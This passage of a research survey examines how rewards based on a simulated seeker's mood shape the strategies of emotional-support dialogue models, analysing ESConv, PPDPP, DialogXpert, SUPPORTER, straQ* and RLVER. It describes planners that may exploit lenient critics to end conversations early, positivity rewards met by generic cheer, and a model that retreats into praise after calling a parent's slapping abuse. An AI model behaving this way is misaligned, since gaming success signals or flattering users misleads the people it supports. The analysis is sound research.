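ESConv includes 196 failed dialogues, which might serve as a contrast to the successful ones. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DecoupledESC*, removed those that failed for non-psychological reasons, such as being incomplete or repetitive. They sorted the errors in the rest into five types: a strategy that doesn't suit the moment, a lack of empathy, an emotional shift that comes too early, a template response, and a misread emotion. But models that they had fine-tuned on the successful conversations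 often made the same types of error.

None of the five problems is "too much advice" or "too few questions". Two concern timing, and a template response can be a generic reassurance. Conversations could also fail Liu and colleagues' quality checks because of message length or relevance, as well as mood, so some of the 196 seekers may have felt better by the end.

### Preference bias in language models

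Models can lean heavily on a few strategies without any reward for relief. Kang and colleagues gave models ESConv conversations, asked each for the next strategy and a reply, and compared the chosen strategy with the human supporter's. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times a model chose strategy $i$ where the person had chosen $j$. Each mismatch counts as a win for $i$ over $j$, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning wins and losses into ratings, gives every strategy a preference $p_i$. All preferences start at 1, and the calculation repeatedly replaces them with

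$$p_i' = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_j/(p_i+p_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(p_i+p_j)}.$$

Kang and colleagues then scale the eight values so that they average 1. A value above 1 means that the model favours the strategy. Preference bias is the standard deviation of the values:

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}(p_i-1)^2}.$$

$B$ is 0 if, for every pair of strategies, a model replaces the first with the second as often as the second with the first, however many mistakes it makes. For example, it would have to replace questions with suggestions as often as suggestions with questions. The maximum is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, when all the preference is on one strategy. ChatGPT scored 1.38 without examples in its prompt. If it favoured one strategy and the other seven were tied, this score would mean a preference of about 4.7 for the favourite and 0.5 for each of the others.

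The table compares some of these results with those that Zhang, Shi and colleagues report for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Agreement is the macro-F1 score, which is the F1 score for matching the human choices, averaged over the eight strategies.

| Model and method | Preference bias | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no examples | 1.38 | 13.5 |
| ChatGPT, revising its reply using its own feedback | 1.53 | 12.4 |
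| ChatGPT, four examples | 0.82 | 16.9 |
| ChatGPT, following a fine-tuned strategy planner | 0.36 | 21.1 |
| LLaMA2-70B, two examples | 0.47 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 2.17 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, revising its reply using its own feedback | 1.45 | 9.6 |

A few examples in the prompt reduced ChatGPT's bias by 40% without changing the model. Asking it to revise its own replies increased the bias, and repeated revisions strengthened the preferences it already had. That resembles the amplification expected from reinforcement learning, but it happened without training or a reward. The same kind of revision reduced the bias in Qwen, so the increase isn't a general property of language models.

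The scores for ChatGPT and Llama 2 are for models that are now several generations old. However, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, still describe a considerable bias, and they use reinforcement learning to reduce it.

Preference bias measures how strongly a model favors some strategies, but not which ones. Two models could both score 1.38, one because it reassures everyone and the other because it gives everyone advice. The preferences for individual strategies are more informative. GPT-4 had low preferences for exploration strategies such as questions, and most of the models Kang and colleagues tested matched people less well in the exploration stage than in the later ones.

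Newer counts show the opposite preference for questions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues compare human and predicted strategies on four random subsets of 500 turns. On average across the subsets, the model chose questions 25.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% for people, and suggestions 19.6%, compared with 15.5%. It chose affirmation and reassurance 10.5% of the time, compared with 16.4%. The preferences listed for the first subset give a bias of about 0.36, far below untrained Qwen's 2.17, so these figures evidently describe a less biased model than untrained Qwen.

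They also trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies and doesn't require running conversations or calculating a mood score. With standard DPO, the models relied heavily on questions. Post-training can therefore skew the mix of strategies toward questions even without a reward for reducing distress.

### Too much advice or too few questions?

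Other research compares models with therapists. In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models write single replies in real therapy conversations and act as the therapist in full simulated ones. They used a GPT-based classifier to check for 13 therapist behaviours. They compared the models with human therapists using 259 conversations in motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that helps people find their own reasons to change.

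All four models gave problem-solving advice more often than the average therapist. The difference ranged from 8.5 percentage points for Llama2-13b to 31.9 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also asked less often about clients' experiences (by 14.2 points) and emotions (by 9.5 points). When clients shared negative emotions, it gave problem-solving advice 18.1 points more often than the average therapist. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the models likely gave more advice because training on human preferences rewards them for helping users complete tasks, but the study didn't test this explanation.

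These models gave comfort as well as advice. All four reflected clients' emotions more often than the average therapist, by 3.4 to 7.9 points, and GPT-4 normalised clients' reactions (treated them as common and understandable) 24.9 points more often. In ESConv's terms, GPT-4 did more problem-solving and validation and asked fewer questions. The classifier's macro-F1 was only 57.7%, so small differences are less certain than the large gap in advice.

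Bai and colleagues found a different pattern in newer models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen-3. Most of them frequently used affirmation, reflection, questions and suggestions, and no single strategy dominated. DeepSeek-R1 asked questions and made suggestions more often than ESConv's supporters did.

Bai and colleagues attribute the earlier findings to how researchers set the task. They often asked a model to predict only one message in a supporter's turn, sometimes the second or third. A model that isn't told it is continuing someone's turn may well choose a different strategy. Bai and colleagues always prompted models after a message from the seeker and let them use several strategies in one reply.

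This explanation is plausible, but the new task was used with newer models and a different prompt, so we can't tell from a comparison with older studies how much each contributed. Bai and colleagues also report raw counts of each strategy rather than its share of all strategies used. This inflates the models' numbers, because the models wrote longer replies than people did and used more strategies in each.

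| Study | Main models | Instruction | Labels per reply | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 2 | Choose a strategy, then reply | One of 8 | ESConv supporters |
| Chiu and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | Act as a professional therapist | Several of 13 | Motivational-interviewing therapists |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-3 | Use one or more strategies | Several of 8 | ESConv supporters |

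Findings about how often models ask questions disagree partly because studies compare the models with different groups of people. GPT-4 asked about experiences in 29.9% of its replies, 14.2 points below the average therapist's rate of about 44%. The peer supporters in ESConv used only 20.9% of their messages for questions of any kind. The units differ, but the same rate of asking can be low for a therapist and high for a peer.

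Prompts had large effects too. When Chiu and colleagues changed GPT-4's instructions to encourage questions about experiences, the frequency of those questions rose from 29.9% to 57.0%. A prompt meant to discourage problem-solving reduced it from 47.6% to 26.5%. The same kind of instruction barely reduced GPT-3.5's problem-solving (from 40.1% to 39.2%), and Llama2-13b asked fewer questions when prompted to ask more. Rewriting the system prompt for an evaluation after training could therefore shift strategy frequencies by more than 20 percentage points, even if the reward had no effect.

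### Strategy shifts that follow distress

In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (April 2026) examined whether models change their strategies as someone seems more distressed. Their audit is the closest evidence to the reward question, although they did not apply a reward for reducing distress.

They took posts from five Reddit communities and split each into passages, usually four to eight, that each contained something to respond to, such as a problem, an emotion or a question. They then sent the passages one at a time to two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Whatever the model replied, the next message was the next passage of the post, so a comforting reply could not make the user feel better or change what came next. Together, the two models produced more than 6,200 replies.

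A larger language model labelled each reply with up to three of twelve strategies from the Social Support Behavior Code, an established scheme for coding supportive messages. The scheme separates advice (suggesting something the person could do) from teaching (giving detailed facts or skills) and referral (pointing to outside help). It has no label for ordinary questions, though it counts gentle questions about feelings as empathy, so the audit can't show whether distress changes how often a model explores the problem.

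Star and colleagues estimated distress with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on conversations that a separate language model had labelled as showing no distress, mild distress, or moderate or greater distress. The probes predicted these labels with a macro-F1 of about 0.76 for Llama and 0.70 for OLMo. Their output estimates the level of user distress represented in the model's activations, and was not used to generate the replies.

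The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each strategy's highest and lowest rates across the three distress levels. A plus sign means the strategy was more common at moderate or greater distress than at no distress.

| Strategy | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | −27.4 | −6.8 |
| Advice | Not significant | −11.8 |
| Referral | +8.7 | +6.1 |
| Validation | +31.0 | Not significant |
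| Empathy | +24.8 | +11.2 |
| Sympathy | Not significant | +16.3 |
| Encouragement | +10.4 | Not significant |

In Llama, teaching fell from 35.8% of replies at the lowest distress level to 8.3% at the highest, while validation rose from 28.4% to 59.4%. People might expect a mood reward to produce this pattern, but Llama received none during the study. Its rate of advice didn't change significantly and its referrals increased, so it didn't move away from problem-solving in general. OLMo gave less advice as distress rose, but it validated in roughly 60–67% of replies at every level.

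Star and colleagues treat the fall in teaching as their most robust result because it occurred in both models and the labels for teaching were fairly reliable. For teaching, the language model that labelled the replies had a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 with one human annotator and 0.53 with the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For validation, the values were only 0.20 and 0.33, and the two people agreed with each other even less, at 0.16. In the sample that all three labelled, one person marked validation in 14.8% of replies, the other in 40.7% and the language model in 54.2%.

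The evidence for a change in teaching is too weak in OLMo to call robust. The tests in the table treat every reply as independent, although replies in the same conversation share a user and a topic. When Star and colleagues accounted for this, Llama's changes in teaching, validation, empathy and encouragement remained significant, but only a decline in compliments remained significant in OLMo.

The limit of three labels could also exaggerate the trade-off. If a reply validates, empathises, encourages and briefly explains something, the annotator must drop one of the four, and the explanation may be the least prominent. The lowest distress level is also a weak reference point because the probes rarely assigned it. In posts that people had labelled as showing no distress, the probes put only 17.6% of turns at that level. Star and colleagues acknowledge that having so few turns at this level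 inflates the apparent shifts at the low end.

The correlation also doesn't establish that perceived distress caused the change. A message about how custody hearings work is likely to seem calmer than one about feeling like a failure, and to invite an explanation rather than comfort. The content of a message could therefore affect both measurements even if the model doesn't use an internal estimate of distress to choose its reply. Llama's use of advice also varied by community, from 66.4% of replies to posts from r/Daddit, a forum for fathers, to 49.8% of replies to posts from r/TwoXChromosomes, a women's forum. Differences between communities remained after the researchers adjusted for distress and position in the conversation.

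The system prompt must also account for some of the comforting, because it included instructions for both models to validate the user's feelings and offer gentle encouragement. The audit didn't include a run under a neutral prompt, so it can't show how much the models would comfort users without those instructions.

One of its examples bears more directly on challenging the user than the percentages do. A parent says they have slapped their children, and Llama replies that this is physical abuse and never okay. When the parent adds that they have mostly kept control but failed a few times, the next reply praises their courage and self-control, though it still includes advice and a referral. Star and colleagues worry that such praise softens an appropriate objection. Although it is only one conversation, it illustrates how a model can challenge a user and then retreat without any reward for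 making the user feel better.

### What this means for blaming the reward

If a model already comforts more when users seem more distressed, finding the same pattern after training doesn't show that the reward created it. The reward may have strengthened the pattern, weakened it or left it alone. Only a comparison with the base model, under the same prompt and scenarios, can show which. Another untrained model can't serve as the baseline. Given identical user messages and instructions, OLMo expressed sympathy in 39.9% of replies and Llama in 3.1%, a larger gap than many plausible effects of training. Base models also differ in which direction they have room to change. The base model in Wang and colleagues' *RLVER*, for instance, leans heavily towards solutions, so it has plenty of room to become more comforting.

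Even a careful before-and-after comparison can mislead if training changes how distressed the seekers are. A simplified example uses Llama's rates from the audit and assumes that every turn is at either the highest or the lowest distress level. If 90% of turns are at the highest level before training, the model validates in 56% of its replies and teaches in 11%. If training then makes the model better at calming people, so that only half of its turns are at the highest level, validation falls to 44% and teaching doubles to 22%, even if the model responds to each level exactly as before.

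In this example, a successful distress-reduction reward makes the overall mix less comforting, although the agent's response to any given seeker hasn't changed. The same effect could hide a real increase in validation at each level of distress. Testing the trained agent on more upset seekers would have the opposite effect, making it look as though the reward had taught the agent to validate. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving the base and trained models identical conversation histories and comparing their next replies. They still need full conversations to see whether the agent asks questions early in a conversation and waits until later to give advice, but in those conversations they should compare turns with similar levels of distress.

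## Planners rewarded for relief

A strategy planner makes such comparisons easier because it outputs a strategy before each reply. But papers on these planners mostly report other results, such as how often conversations succeed, how long they last and how closely the planner's choices match those of human supporters. The evidence about the strategy mix comes from ablations (tests that remove one part of a system), human ratings, published conversations and, for one planner, accuracy figures that allow a rough estimate of its choices.

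### A training episode in PPDPP

Deng and colleagues call their 2023 system PPDPP, for "plug-and-play dialogue policy planner". The planner, a RoBERTa-large model, first learned to imitate the supporters in 1,040 ESConv conversations, then went through 1,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A 2023 version of ChatGPT played the therapist, the patient and the critic, with a separate prompt for each role.

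An episode starts with a case from ESConv, such as someone who fears losing their job after reading an email about cost-cutting. That description becomes the patient's opening message. The planner reads the conversation so far and picks a strategy, and a fixed list supplies the matching instruction. For "Question", the instruction is to ask the patient to elaborate on what they just described. The therapist model follows the instruction in one short sentence, and the patient model, which isn't given the strategy, answers in another. Because each reply is only one sentence, the therapist can't easily reassure the patient and ask a question in the same turn, so the planner generally has to choose between them.

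The critic then gives its ten answers about the patient's state, each of which has a fixed value.

| Critic's answer | Value |
|---|---|
| The patient feels worse | −1 |
| The patient feels the same | −0.5 |
| The patient feels better | 0.5 |
| The issue has been solved | 1 |

The conversation ends once the average is high enough. Until then, the planner receives the −0.1 penalty each turn and picks another strategy, up to the eight-turn limit. The discount factor is 0.999, so a reward seven turns away keeps more than 99% of its value, and an early question can get almost full credit for a later success.

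### What the "solved" verdict rewards

The success threshold is 0.5, which is the average when all ten answers are "feels better". In Deng and colleagues' main text, the average must be at least 0.5, so an improvement in mood is enough, but in their appendix it must be above 0.5, so at least one of the ten answers has to be "solved". Even the stricter rule is lenient, since nine answers of "feels better" and one of "solved" would pass with an average of 0.55.

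Suppose the planner always begins by reflecting the patient's feelings. The table shows the reward for several possible continuations, using invented verdicts and deducting 0.1 for each turn before the last.

| After the opening reflection | Final verdicts | Success on turn | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 9 "better", 1 "solved" | 2 | 0.45 |
| Suggestion | 10 "solved" | 2 | 0.90 |
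| One question, then a suggestion | 10 "solved" | 3 | 0.80 |
| Four questions, then a suggestion | 10 "solved" | 6 | 0.50 |

If the critic classifies suggestions as solutions, the reward strongly favors them over reassurance. Reassurance that barely passes the threshold also ends the conversation before the planner can receive a higher verdict. This reward could therefore push an agent away from pure comfort, whereas one would expect a reward based only on mood to push it toward comfort.

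The effect on questions depends on whether the critic rates an informed suggestion higher than a generic one. Each change from "better" to "solved" raises the average by 0.05, so a question has to produce two such changes to offset the 0.1 penalty for the turn it takes. If the critic would have rated the suggestion as highly without the question, asking it only lowers the reward by 0.1. The turn limit also discourages questions, because PPDPP has at most eight replies in which to explore the problem, comfort the patient and suggest something, whereas ESConv supporters wrote about 14 messages per conversation.

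A printed conversation about the threatened job suggests that the critic can judge a conversation successful on little evidence. PPDPP chose reflection, then reassurance, then suggestions, without asking a question. When instructed to give suggestions, the therapist model only said that the patient was not alone and that they would find ways to cope together. The patient replied that they were ready to do so, and the conversation ended as a success after three turns. A log of the planner's choices would record problem-solving for that last turn, although the therapist model had offered reassurance.

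Ask-an-Expert, a system in which a second language model gives free-form advice before each reply, took seven turns on the same case. It suggested mindfulness on the fifth turn and explained how to practise it on the sixth. The patient promised to try, but the conversation counted as a success only after another exchange of encouragement and thanks. The critic marked the case as solved sooner after a vague offer of help than after a specific technique. One case can't establish a general tendency, but it shows that a conversation can count as solved when the patient has no plan.

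### What PPDPP learned

The test set has 130 cases, and the same kind of critic judges success in testing as in training.

| System | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without a planner | 76.9% | 5.10 |
| Planner trained only by imitation | 73.1% | 5.24 |
| Planner trained only by reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 4.68 |
| Planner trained by both | 84.6% | 4.56 |

Reinforcement learning raised the number of successes from 95 to 110. The reward must have changed the planner's choices, because the models that write the replies and play the patient stayed the same. But Deng and colleagues don't report how often the planner chose each strategy before or after this training, so we can't tell which strategies it came to choose more often. The training also raised success when Vicuna or Llama 2 replaced ChatGPT as the therapist, so the gain is less likely to depend on how one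 model carries out the instructions.

Imitating human supporters worked slightly less well than using no planner. Either the human mix of strategies was a poor fit for short simulated conversations, or the planner hadn't learned when to use each strategy. The planner that skipped imitation had a success rate within one percentage point of the fully trained planner's, so starting from human choices made little difference to success. These results don't show whether both planners ended with the same mix of strategies. If they did, that would be evidence against the idea that training mostly preserves the strategies that were common at the start.

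Three annotators compared PPDPP, the trained planner, with other systems on 100 ESConv dialogues. PPDPP beat Ask-an-Expert on the helpfulness of its suggestions (52% to 12%) and on exploring the problem (31% to 15%), but lost on comforting (14% to 27%). Deng and colleagues attribute Ask-an-Expert's strength in comforting to its mostly empathetic advice. PPDPP beat two other systems on both suggestions (38% to 15% and 33% to 29%) and comforting.

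These results don't fit a simple shift towards comfort. They also don't isolate the reward's effect, because the annotators didn't compare PPDPP with its imitation-trained version. Suggestions can also improve without becoming more frequent.

The planner's training also depends on how realistic the simulated patient is. Two annotators compared messages from ChatGPT-based simulators and from people across PPDPP's three tasks, which also include bargaining and tutoring. In multi-turn conversations, they rated the simulator's messages more natural in 36% of comparisons and the people's in 18%. They also judged whether messages fitted the assigned role, but neither measure tests whether the simulated patient is comforted by the same replies as a real person. If the simulated patient calmed down too easily, any fluent reply would be rewarded, and the planner would then learn from the turn penalty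 mainly to finish early.

### Shorter conversations

*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement of simulated seeker and critic, but a different planner. A language model proposes four strategies from a fixed list. A small network then estimates the reward expected from each, from that turn to the end of the conversation, and usually picks the strategy with the highest estimate. During training it also tries other proposals, which should help with exploration, but a strategy that the language model never proposes cannot be chosen. Another component estimates the seeker's emotion after each message and passes that estimate to the planner.

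With Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, DialogXpert succeeded in 98.8% of ESConv cases and took an average of 2.31 turns. Without reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 94.0% of cases and took 3.53 turns, 1.22 more. With reinforcement learning but no emotion estimates, it succeeded in 96.1% of cases and took 3.08 turns.

With an average of 2.31 turns, an agent has little time for exploration. If each reply uses one strategy, an agent that asks one question and then makes one suggestion uses questions 50% of the time, far above the 20.9% share among ESConv supporters. Without that question, its share is 0%. In conversations this short, the number of questions per conversation is more informative than their share.

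The critic may also account for some of the speed, since Rakib and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes ends ESConv dialogues too early. If it classifies a polite reply as a solved problem, a planner can shorten its conversations by learning which strategies produce polite replies.

Rakib and colleagues also asked four annotators to compare DialogXpert with PPDPP on 20 dialogues, with the same language model writing the replies for both. DialogXpert won on exploring the problem by 60% to 35%, on comforting by 52% to 45% and overall by 51% to 41%. The annotators also rated suggestions, but the researchers don't claim that DialogXpert did better on those. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that faster success made the agent worse at identifying problems. The main results include success rates and turn counts, but not how often the agent used each strategy.

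### How far ahead the planner looks

If a mood reward discourages questions because their benefits arrive late, planners that look further ahead should ask more of them. The clearest comparison comes from an earlier system, MultiESC, which *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* introduced in 2022. MultiESC doesn't use reinforcement learning. It gives each possible strategy a score that combines how likely a human supporter would be to use it with the feedback expected from the seeker:

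$$F(s) = \log P(s \mid \text{conversation}) + 0.7\,h(s).$$

(The published formula has a minus sign before the logarithm. Since the system picks the highest score, that would favour the least likely strategies, so the sign is presumably a mistake.)

To calculate $h(s)$, MultiESC looks two turns ahead. It generates the six most likely strategy sequences that begin with $s$, predicts the seeker's rating after each, and sums the ratings, weighted by each sequence's probability. The developers merged the labels for suggestions and information and gave greetings their own label. They excluded the remaining "Others" messages from the planner's training, which left seven strategies.

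The developers trained the rating predictor on the 1-to-5 scores that ESConv seekers gave during their chats. Because few of those scores were low, they added 5,000 random strategy sequences, each labelled with a score of 1. This teaches the predictor to give unusual sequences low scores, whatever a seeker would have thought of them. The lookahead score therefore favours conversations that resemble human ones as well as those that people rated highly.

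Four graduate students played the seekers in 128 ESConv cases and compared the full system with a version that had no lookahead.

| Criterion | Preferred lookahead | Preferred no lookahead | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the problem | 46.9% | 28.9% | 14.2% |
| Helpful suggestions | 44.5% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| Empathy | 35.9% | 39.1% | 25.0% |
| Overall support | 46.1% | 32.0% | 21.9% |

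The advantage in exploration was statistically significant at the 5% level, while the advantages in suggestions and overall support were significant only at the 10% level. The difference in empathy was not significant. Looking ahead therefore seems to have improved exploration and problem-solving without making the system more comforting, as expected from the argument about delayed benefits.

In one of MultiESC's examples, a seeker says that friends keep mocking their face. The version with lookahead chooses a question, "Have you tried talking to them about it?", which is also a fairly clear hint about what to do. The version without lookahead shares a similar experience. The paper lists how often each strategy occurs in the ESConv data, but not how often either version of the planner chose each one, so the ratings are the main evidence for a shift in strategy.

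Looking ahead has a different effect when the planner's goal is a success verdict. Rakib and colleagues reproduce results for DPDP, a 2024 planner that can simulate several continuations of a conversation before it picks a strategy. The researchers varied how often DPDP ran these simulations on ESConv.

| Choices made with simulated continuations | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 3.61 |
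| 21.9% | 91.5% | 3.42 |
| 46.5% | 96.9% | 2.95 |
| 68.3% | 97.7% | 2.72 |
| 100% | 99.2% | 2.13 |

Each increase in simulation led to faster success. DPDP may have asked better questions or learned to skip them; these figures don't show which. But planning further ahead doesn't guarantee longer exploration. MultiESC looks ahead to ratings from people who had chatted for more than 20 minutes on average, while DPDP looks ahead to a verdict that can end the conversation after one or two replies.

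In PPDPP's experiments on three tasks, Ask-an-Expert did relatively well in the first few turns and then fell behind. Deng and colleagues explain that detailed feedback helps it in simple situations but not in complicated ones. A test set of mostly simple cases could therefore make early empathy look sufficient.

### Rewarding positive replies

*Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SUPPORTER, a system that deals with emotion more directly, rather than choosing between questions, reassurance and suggestions. Before writing a reply, it chooses twice among eight "experts", small networks that predict positive or negative emotions or keywords in the conversation so far or in the seeker's next message. The chosen experts' output then guides the wording.

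Two of the four rewards concern emotion, and the other two keep replies relevant to the conversation. The main emotional reward uses a classifier $f$ that scores how positive a message sounds. For a reply $y$ on turn $T$, it is

$$r = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{20}\right)\bigl[f(y)-f(c_t)\bigr],$$

where $c_t$ is the seeker's message on turn $t$. Only $f(y)$ depends on the reply, and the cosines that multiply it add up to about 0.99 on turn 1, 4.35 on turn 5 and 5.85 on turn 10. The reward for sounding positive is therefore nearly six times larger on turn 10 than on turn 1. Zhou and colleagues designed it this way so that the agent would begin with empathy and become more encouraging later.

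This reward measures how positive the reply sounds, not whether the seeker feels relief. "You're strong and you'll get through this" would probably score higher than "That sounds painful", although both are validation. A neutral question would gain little reward. The planner could therefore learn to replace reflections of feeling with encouragement while the total share of validation stayed the same.

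The other emotional reward is larger when the reply's positivity is close to that of the seeker's next message. But SUPPORTER learns from recorded ESConv chats, so the next message responds to what the human supporter wrote, and a better reply from SUPPORTER can't change it. The system also adds up future rewards only across the two choices of expert within a single reply, so it can't learn to ask a question now to give better advice later.

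SUPPORTER scored 0.743 on the main emotional measure, and a version without the emotional rewards scored 0.664. That is good evidence that the rewards made replies more positive, but this measure is the reward itself. An older system, MoEL, reached 0.658 partly through generic lines such as "I am glad I could help you", so generic cheerful replies can score well. SUPPORTER's replies were also slightly less coherent with the conversation than those of two comparison systems, which Zhou and colleagues accept as a tradeoff for moving away from negative topics.

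Three crowdworkers played support seekers in 100 situations and judged SUPPORTER more supportive than a version of BlenderBot trained on ESConv, by 59.2% to 34.1%. They didn't compare it with the version without the emotional rewards, so we can't attribute their preference to those rewards alone.

### An estimate of the strategy mix

The nearest thing to a before-and-after count comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Convert Language Model into a Value-based Strategic Planner*. Their planner, straQ*, is a language model with about one billion parameters that learns a value for each of the eight ESConv strategies. The value of strategy $a$ in conversation state $s$ should satisfy

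$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the current turn, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

In one version of the reward, GPT-4 rates how suitable each recorded reply is. In the other, the planner gets a higher reward for the strategy that the human supporter used than for a random alternative. In both versions, the planner learns from existing ESConv conversations, and the reward doesn't measure a change in mood.

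Wang, Zhao and colleagues also report how accurately two systems predicted each strategy: a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters that they fine-tuned on ESConv, and the straQ* planner. These figures allow a rough estimate of how often each system chose each strategy. If $R$ is the proportion of a strategy's real uses that the system predicted correctly, and $F_1$ is its F1 score for that strategy, then

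$$\frac{\text{times chosen by the system}}{\text{times used by people}} = \frac{2R}{F_1} - 1.$$

A result of 1 means that the system chose the strategy as often as the human supporters did.

| Strategy | GPT-4's average rating | Fine-tuned Llama 3 | straQ* planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3.54 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | 3.48 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reflection of Feelings | 3.65 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
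| Self-disclosure | 3.48 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | 3.76 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Providing Suggestions | 3.77 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Information | 3.75 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Others | 3.77 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The planner made far fewer suggestions than the fine-tuned model and reflected feelings much more often. Most of the change brought its mix of strategies closer to the human one. It still made suggestions and asked questions more often than people did, and it offered reassurance about as often as the fine-tuned model. The change is therefore not clear evidence of the shift from problem-solving to validation that a mood reward might cause.

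The two systems also differ in size as well as reward, and one only chooses strategies while the other writes replies too. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained the planner by ordinary imitation, without learning values, it matched 46.2% of human choices, compared with 46.8% for straQ* with the imitation reward. Having a dedicated planner therefore seems to explain most of the improvement.

These figures may also be mislabelled. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute them to the version of the planner that GPT-4 rewarded, but the eight F1 scores average 42.8, which is closer to the overall score they report for the imitation version (43.2) than to the one for the GPT-4 version (39.0). The breakdown therefore probably describes the imitation version. The entry for restatements also implies an impossible precision of more than 100%. The estimates are good enough to show that the planner didn't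 stop asking questions, but not to show how GPT-4's ratings affected its mix of strategies.

In GPT-4's ratings, the average reward was almost the same for reassurance and suggestions, and about 0.2 lower for questions. Some of that gap may come from timing, because supporters ask questions early, when they know little about the problem. Training a planner only on these averages would not favour reassurance over suggestions, but it would slightly discourage questions.

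The two versions of straQ* give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in their reward. The version rewarded with GPT-4's ratings of how suitable a reply was matched human choices less often than the other (41.2% against 46.8%), but it also relied less heavily on a few strategies, with a preference bias of 0.57 against 0.80.

One printed example shows how later rewards can work against a question. A seeker says that drinking has damaged their marriage. Llama 3 without a planner summarises the problem and asks to hear more, which earns a rating of 4. The planner chooses a restatement without a question, which earns only 3, but it follows with a reflection of feelings rated 4 and praise rated 5. The published values fit a discount factor of about 0.85:

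$$3 + 0.85(4) + 0.85^2(5) \approx 10.0$$

$$4 + 0.85(3) + 0.85^2(2) \approx 8.0.$$

The less inquisitive opening has the higher value, despite its lower immediate rating. But both systems receive the same next messages from the seeker, taken from the original chat, so the question couldn't produce any new information. Its value here comes only from the ratings of the replies that followed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also varied the discount factor, but they report its effect on accuracy and on similarity to human replies, not on how often the planner asked questions.

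### What the researchers measured

| System | Choices | Reward or score | Horizon | Evidence about strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiESC (2022) | Seven strategies | Predicted seeker rating | Two turns | Human ratings with and without lookahead |
| SUPPORTER (2023) | Eight emotion and keyword experts | Positivity and coherence | One reply | Positivity of replies, but no named strategies |
| PPDPP (2023) | Eight strategies | Critic's verdict and a turn penalty | Up to eight turns | Human ratings and sample conversations, but no strategy shares |
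| straQ* (2025) | Eight strategies | GPT-4 ratings or imitation | Later turns, discounted | Accuracy for each strategy |
| DialogXpert (2025) | Four proposals from a fixed list | Critic's verdict | Whole conversation | Human ratings, success rates and turn counts |

PPDPP would be the easiest of these systems to use for the missing count, because its code is public and its imitation-trained planner is exactly the base model that the comparison needs. Researchers could give this planner and the reward-trained one the same ESConv histories and record their choices at each turn. They could then repeat the comparison after training without the turn penalty, and again with "better" and "solved" worth the same, to see how much of any shift comes from the reward for relief and how much from the pressure to finish. They would also need to label the written replies, since an instruction to make a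 suggestion can still produce another reassurance.

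## Models trained end to end on a simulated user's mood

RLVER, a training method from the Chinese technology company Tencent, applies its reward to the model that writes the replies, whereas PPDPP's reward trained only the planner. Wang and colleagues released RLVER in July 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They counted the model's strategies at intervals during training, giving a before-and-after record that the planner papers mostly lack.

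### How the simulated seeker's mood changes

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, RLVER's user simulator, to test how well language models support people. To create a seeker, a language model generates a persona from an age, some personality traits and a few sentences the character might say to friends. It then writes a background story around a hidden goal, such as wanting sincere praise. The story includes rules for which kinds of reply improve or worsen the character's mood.

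After each reply from the agent, the simulator infers what the agent meant and judges whether the reply fits the hidden goal. It then writes the character's inner thoughts and changes the emotion score by up to 10 points in either direction. In a second prompt, the simulator is given the new score and writes the character's next message, which may hint at the hidden goal but must not state it. The character says thank you and goodbye when the score reaches 100, and ends the conversation if the score gets very low.

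In one of SAGE's examples, a character has been going to lots of events but feels that something is missing. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o describes a search for deeper connection and asks which piece is missing, which raises the character's mood score from 40 to 50. DeepSeek-R1 suggests noticing the moments that excite the character, and the score falls from 40 to 35. OpenAI's o3 replies with a long list of possible gaps and exercises, and the score rises from 40 to 45. So the simulator can raise the score after a question, and it doesn't always lower the score after advice.

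The limit of 10 points per reply makes it harder for a question to raise the total score. Even the best suggestion can't score more than the best reassurance, so a question that doesn't itself improve the user's mood has to improve several later replies. If each reassurance scores 6 points, four total 24, while a question that scores nothing, followed by three well-informed replies that score 9 each, totals 27. But if each reassurance scores 8 points, four total 32, and the three replies after such a question can total at most 30.

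The simulator's prompt defines the emotion score as a combination of mood and engagement, including whether the character enjoys the conversation, so the score doesn't measure distress alone. A character who enjoys complaining about a colleague could score highly while feeling no better about the problem.

### Checks on the simulator

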